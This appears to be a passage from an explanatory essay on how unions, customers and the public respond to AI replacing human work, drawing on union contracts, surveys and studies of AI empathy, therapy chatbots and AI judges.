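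The dockworkers could win this because a strike at a few dozen ports quickly disrupts trade across the country. But unions with that power do not always use it to block automation. Pacific coast dockworkers accepted it in a 2008 contract in return for other benefits, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated.

In film and television, unions mostly won control over how studios use AI. After writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, they won a three-year contract that prevented studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. Studios also had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave to a writer. A writer could still use AI if the studio agreed. Actors won the right to consent to digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for them. These terms make it harder for a studio to replace people cheaply, but still allow many uses of AI in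 production.

Nurses have begun to win similar protections. Nearly 15,000 nurses at private hospitals in New York City went on strike in January 2026, mainly over staffing, pay and benefits. The contracts that ended the strike included safeguards on AI. Nurses have also sought help from legislators. A 2025 Oregon law bars AI systems from using the title "nurse", but it does not stop hospitals from giving AI some of a nurse's tasks.

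Few workers can bargain for such terms, since only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union. Most of the office jobs that AI agents could do first are not unionized. A contract also covers only the employers that sign it, so a film company outside the agreement could use AI freely and compete on price.

### Where people may go on wanting a human

Customers often ask for a person because the automated system handles their problem badly. In a survey the research firm Gartner published in 2024, 64% of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and their main worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. In 2025, the payments company Klarna began recruiting human agents again after relying heavily on a chatbot, so that customers could always speak to someone. The preference for a person could disappear if AI solved customers'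 problems quickly.

Reluctance to accept AI is more likely to last where people value the human involvement itself. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) showed people supportive messages written by AI, but told some of them that a person had written the messages. Those who believed this found the messages more empathic and comforting. A better model could not have closed the gap, because the words were the same.

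People may still accept emotional support from AI. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a therapy chatbot with 210 adults, and the participants with depression who used it improved much more than those on a waiting list. They also reported a bond with it similar to what patients report with human therapists. In Anthropic's survey, therapy and relief from loneliness were among the benefits Americans hoped for least, but people's general hopes for AI may not predict what they accept when they cannot get an appointment.

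Price can also outweigh a preference for humans. Suppose a client thinks an hour with a human therapist is worth $200 and an hour with an AI is worth $120. If the therapist charges $150 and the AI costs $5, the client gains $50 from seeing the therapist and $115 from using the AI, and so would choose the AI despite preferring the therapist. Human therapy might then become something that mainly richer people buy, or that insurers pay for only in difficult cases.

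The parties to a court case cannot choose a cheaper judge, and the losing side has to accept the decision. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge who followed the same procedure. But an AI judge that held a hearing and gave understandable reasons could seem as fair as a human judge who did neither. Some of the preference for human judges may therefore depend on whether people feel heard.

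Audiences for sport and live performance pay mostly to see human effort. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, and people still watch human players whom a phone could beat. Relatively few people earn a living from sport or performance. Many more care for children or older people. Families may want a person for this work as much for the company as for the practical help, though a shortage of carers could lead some to accept a machine.
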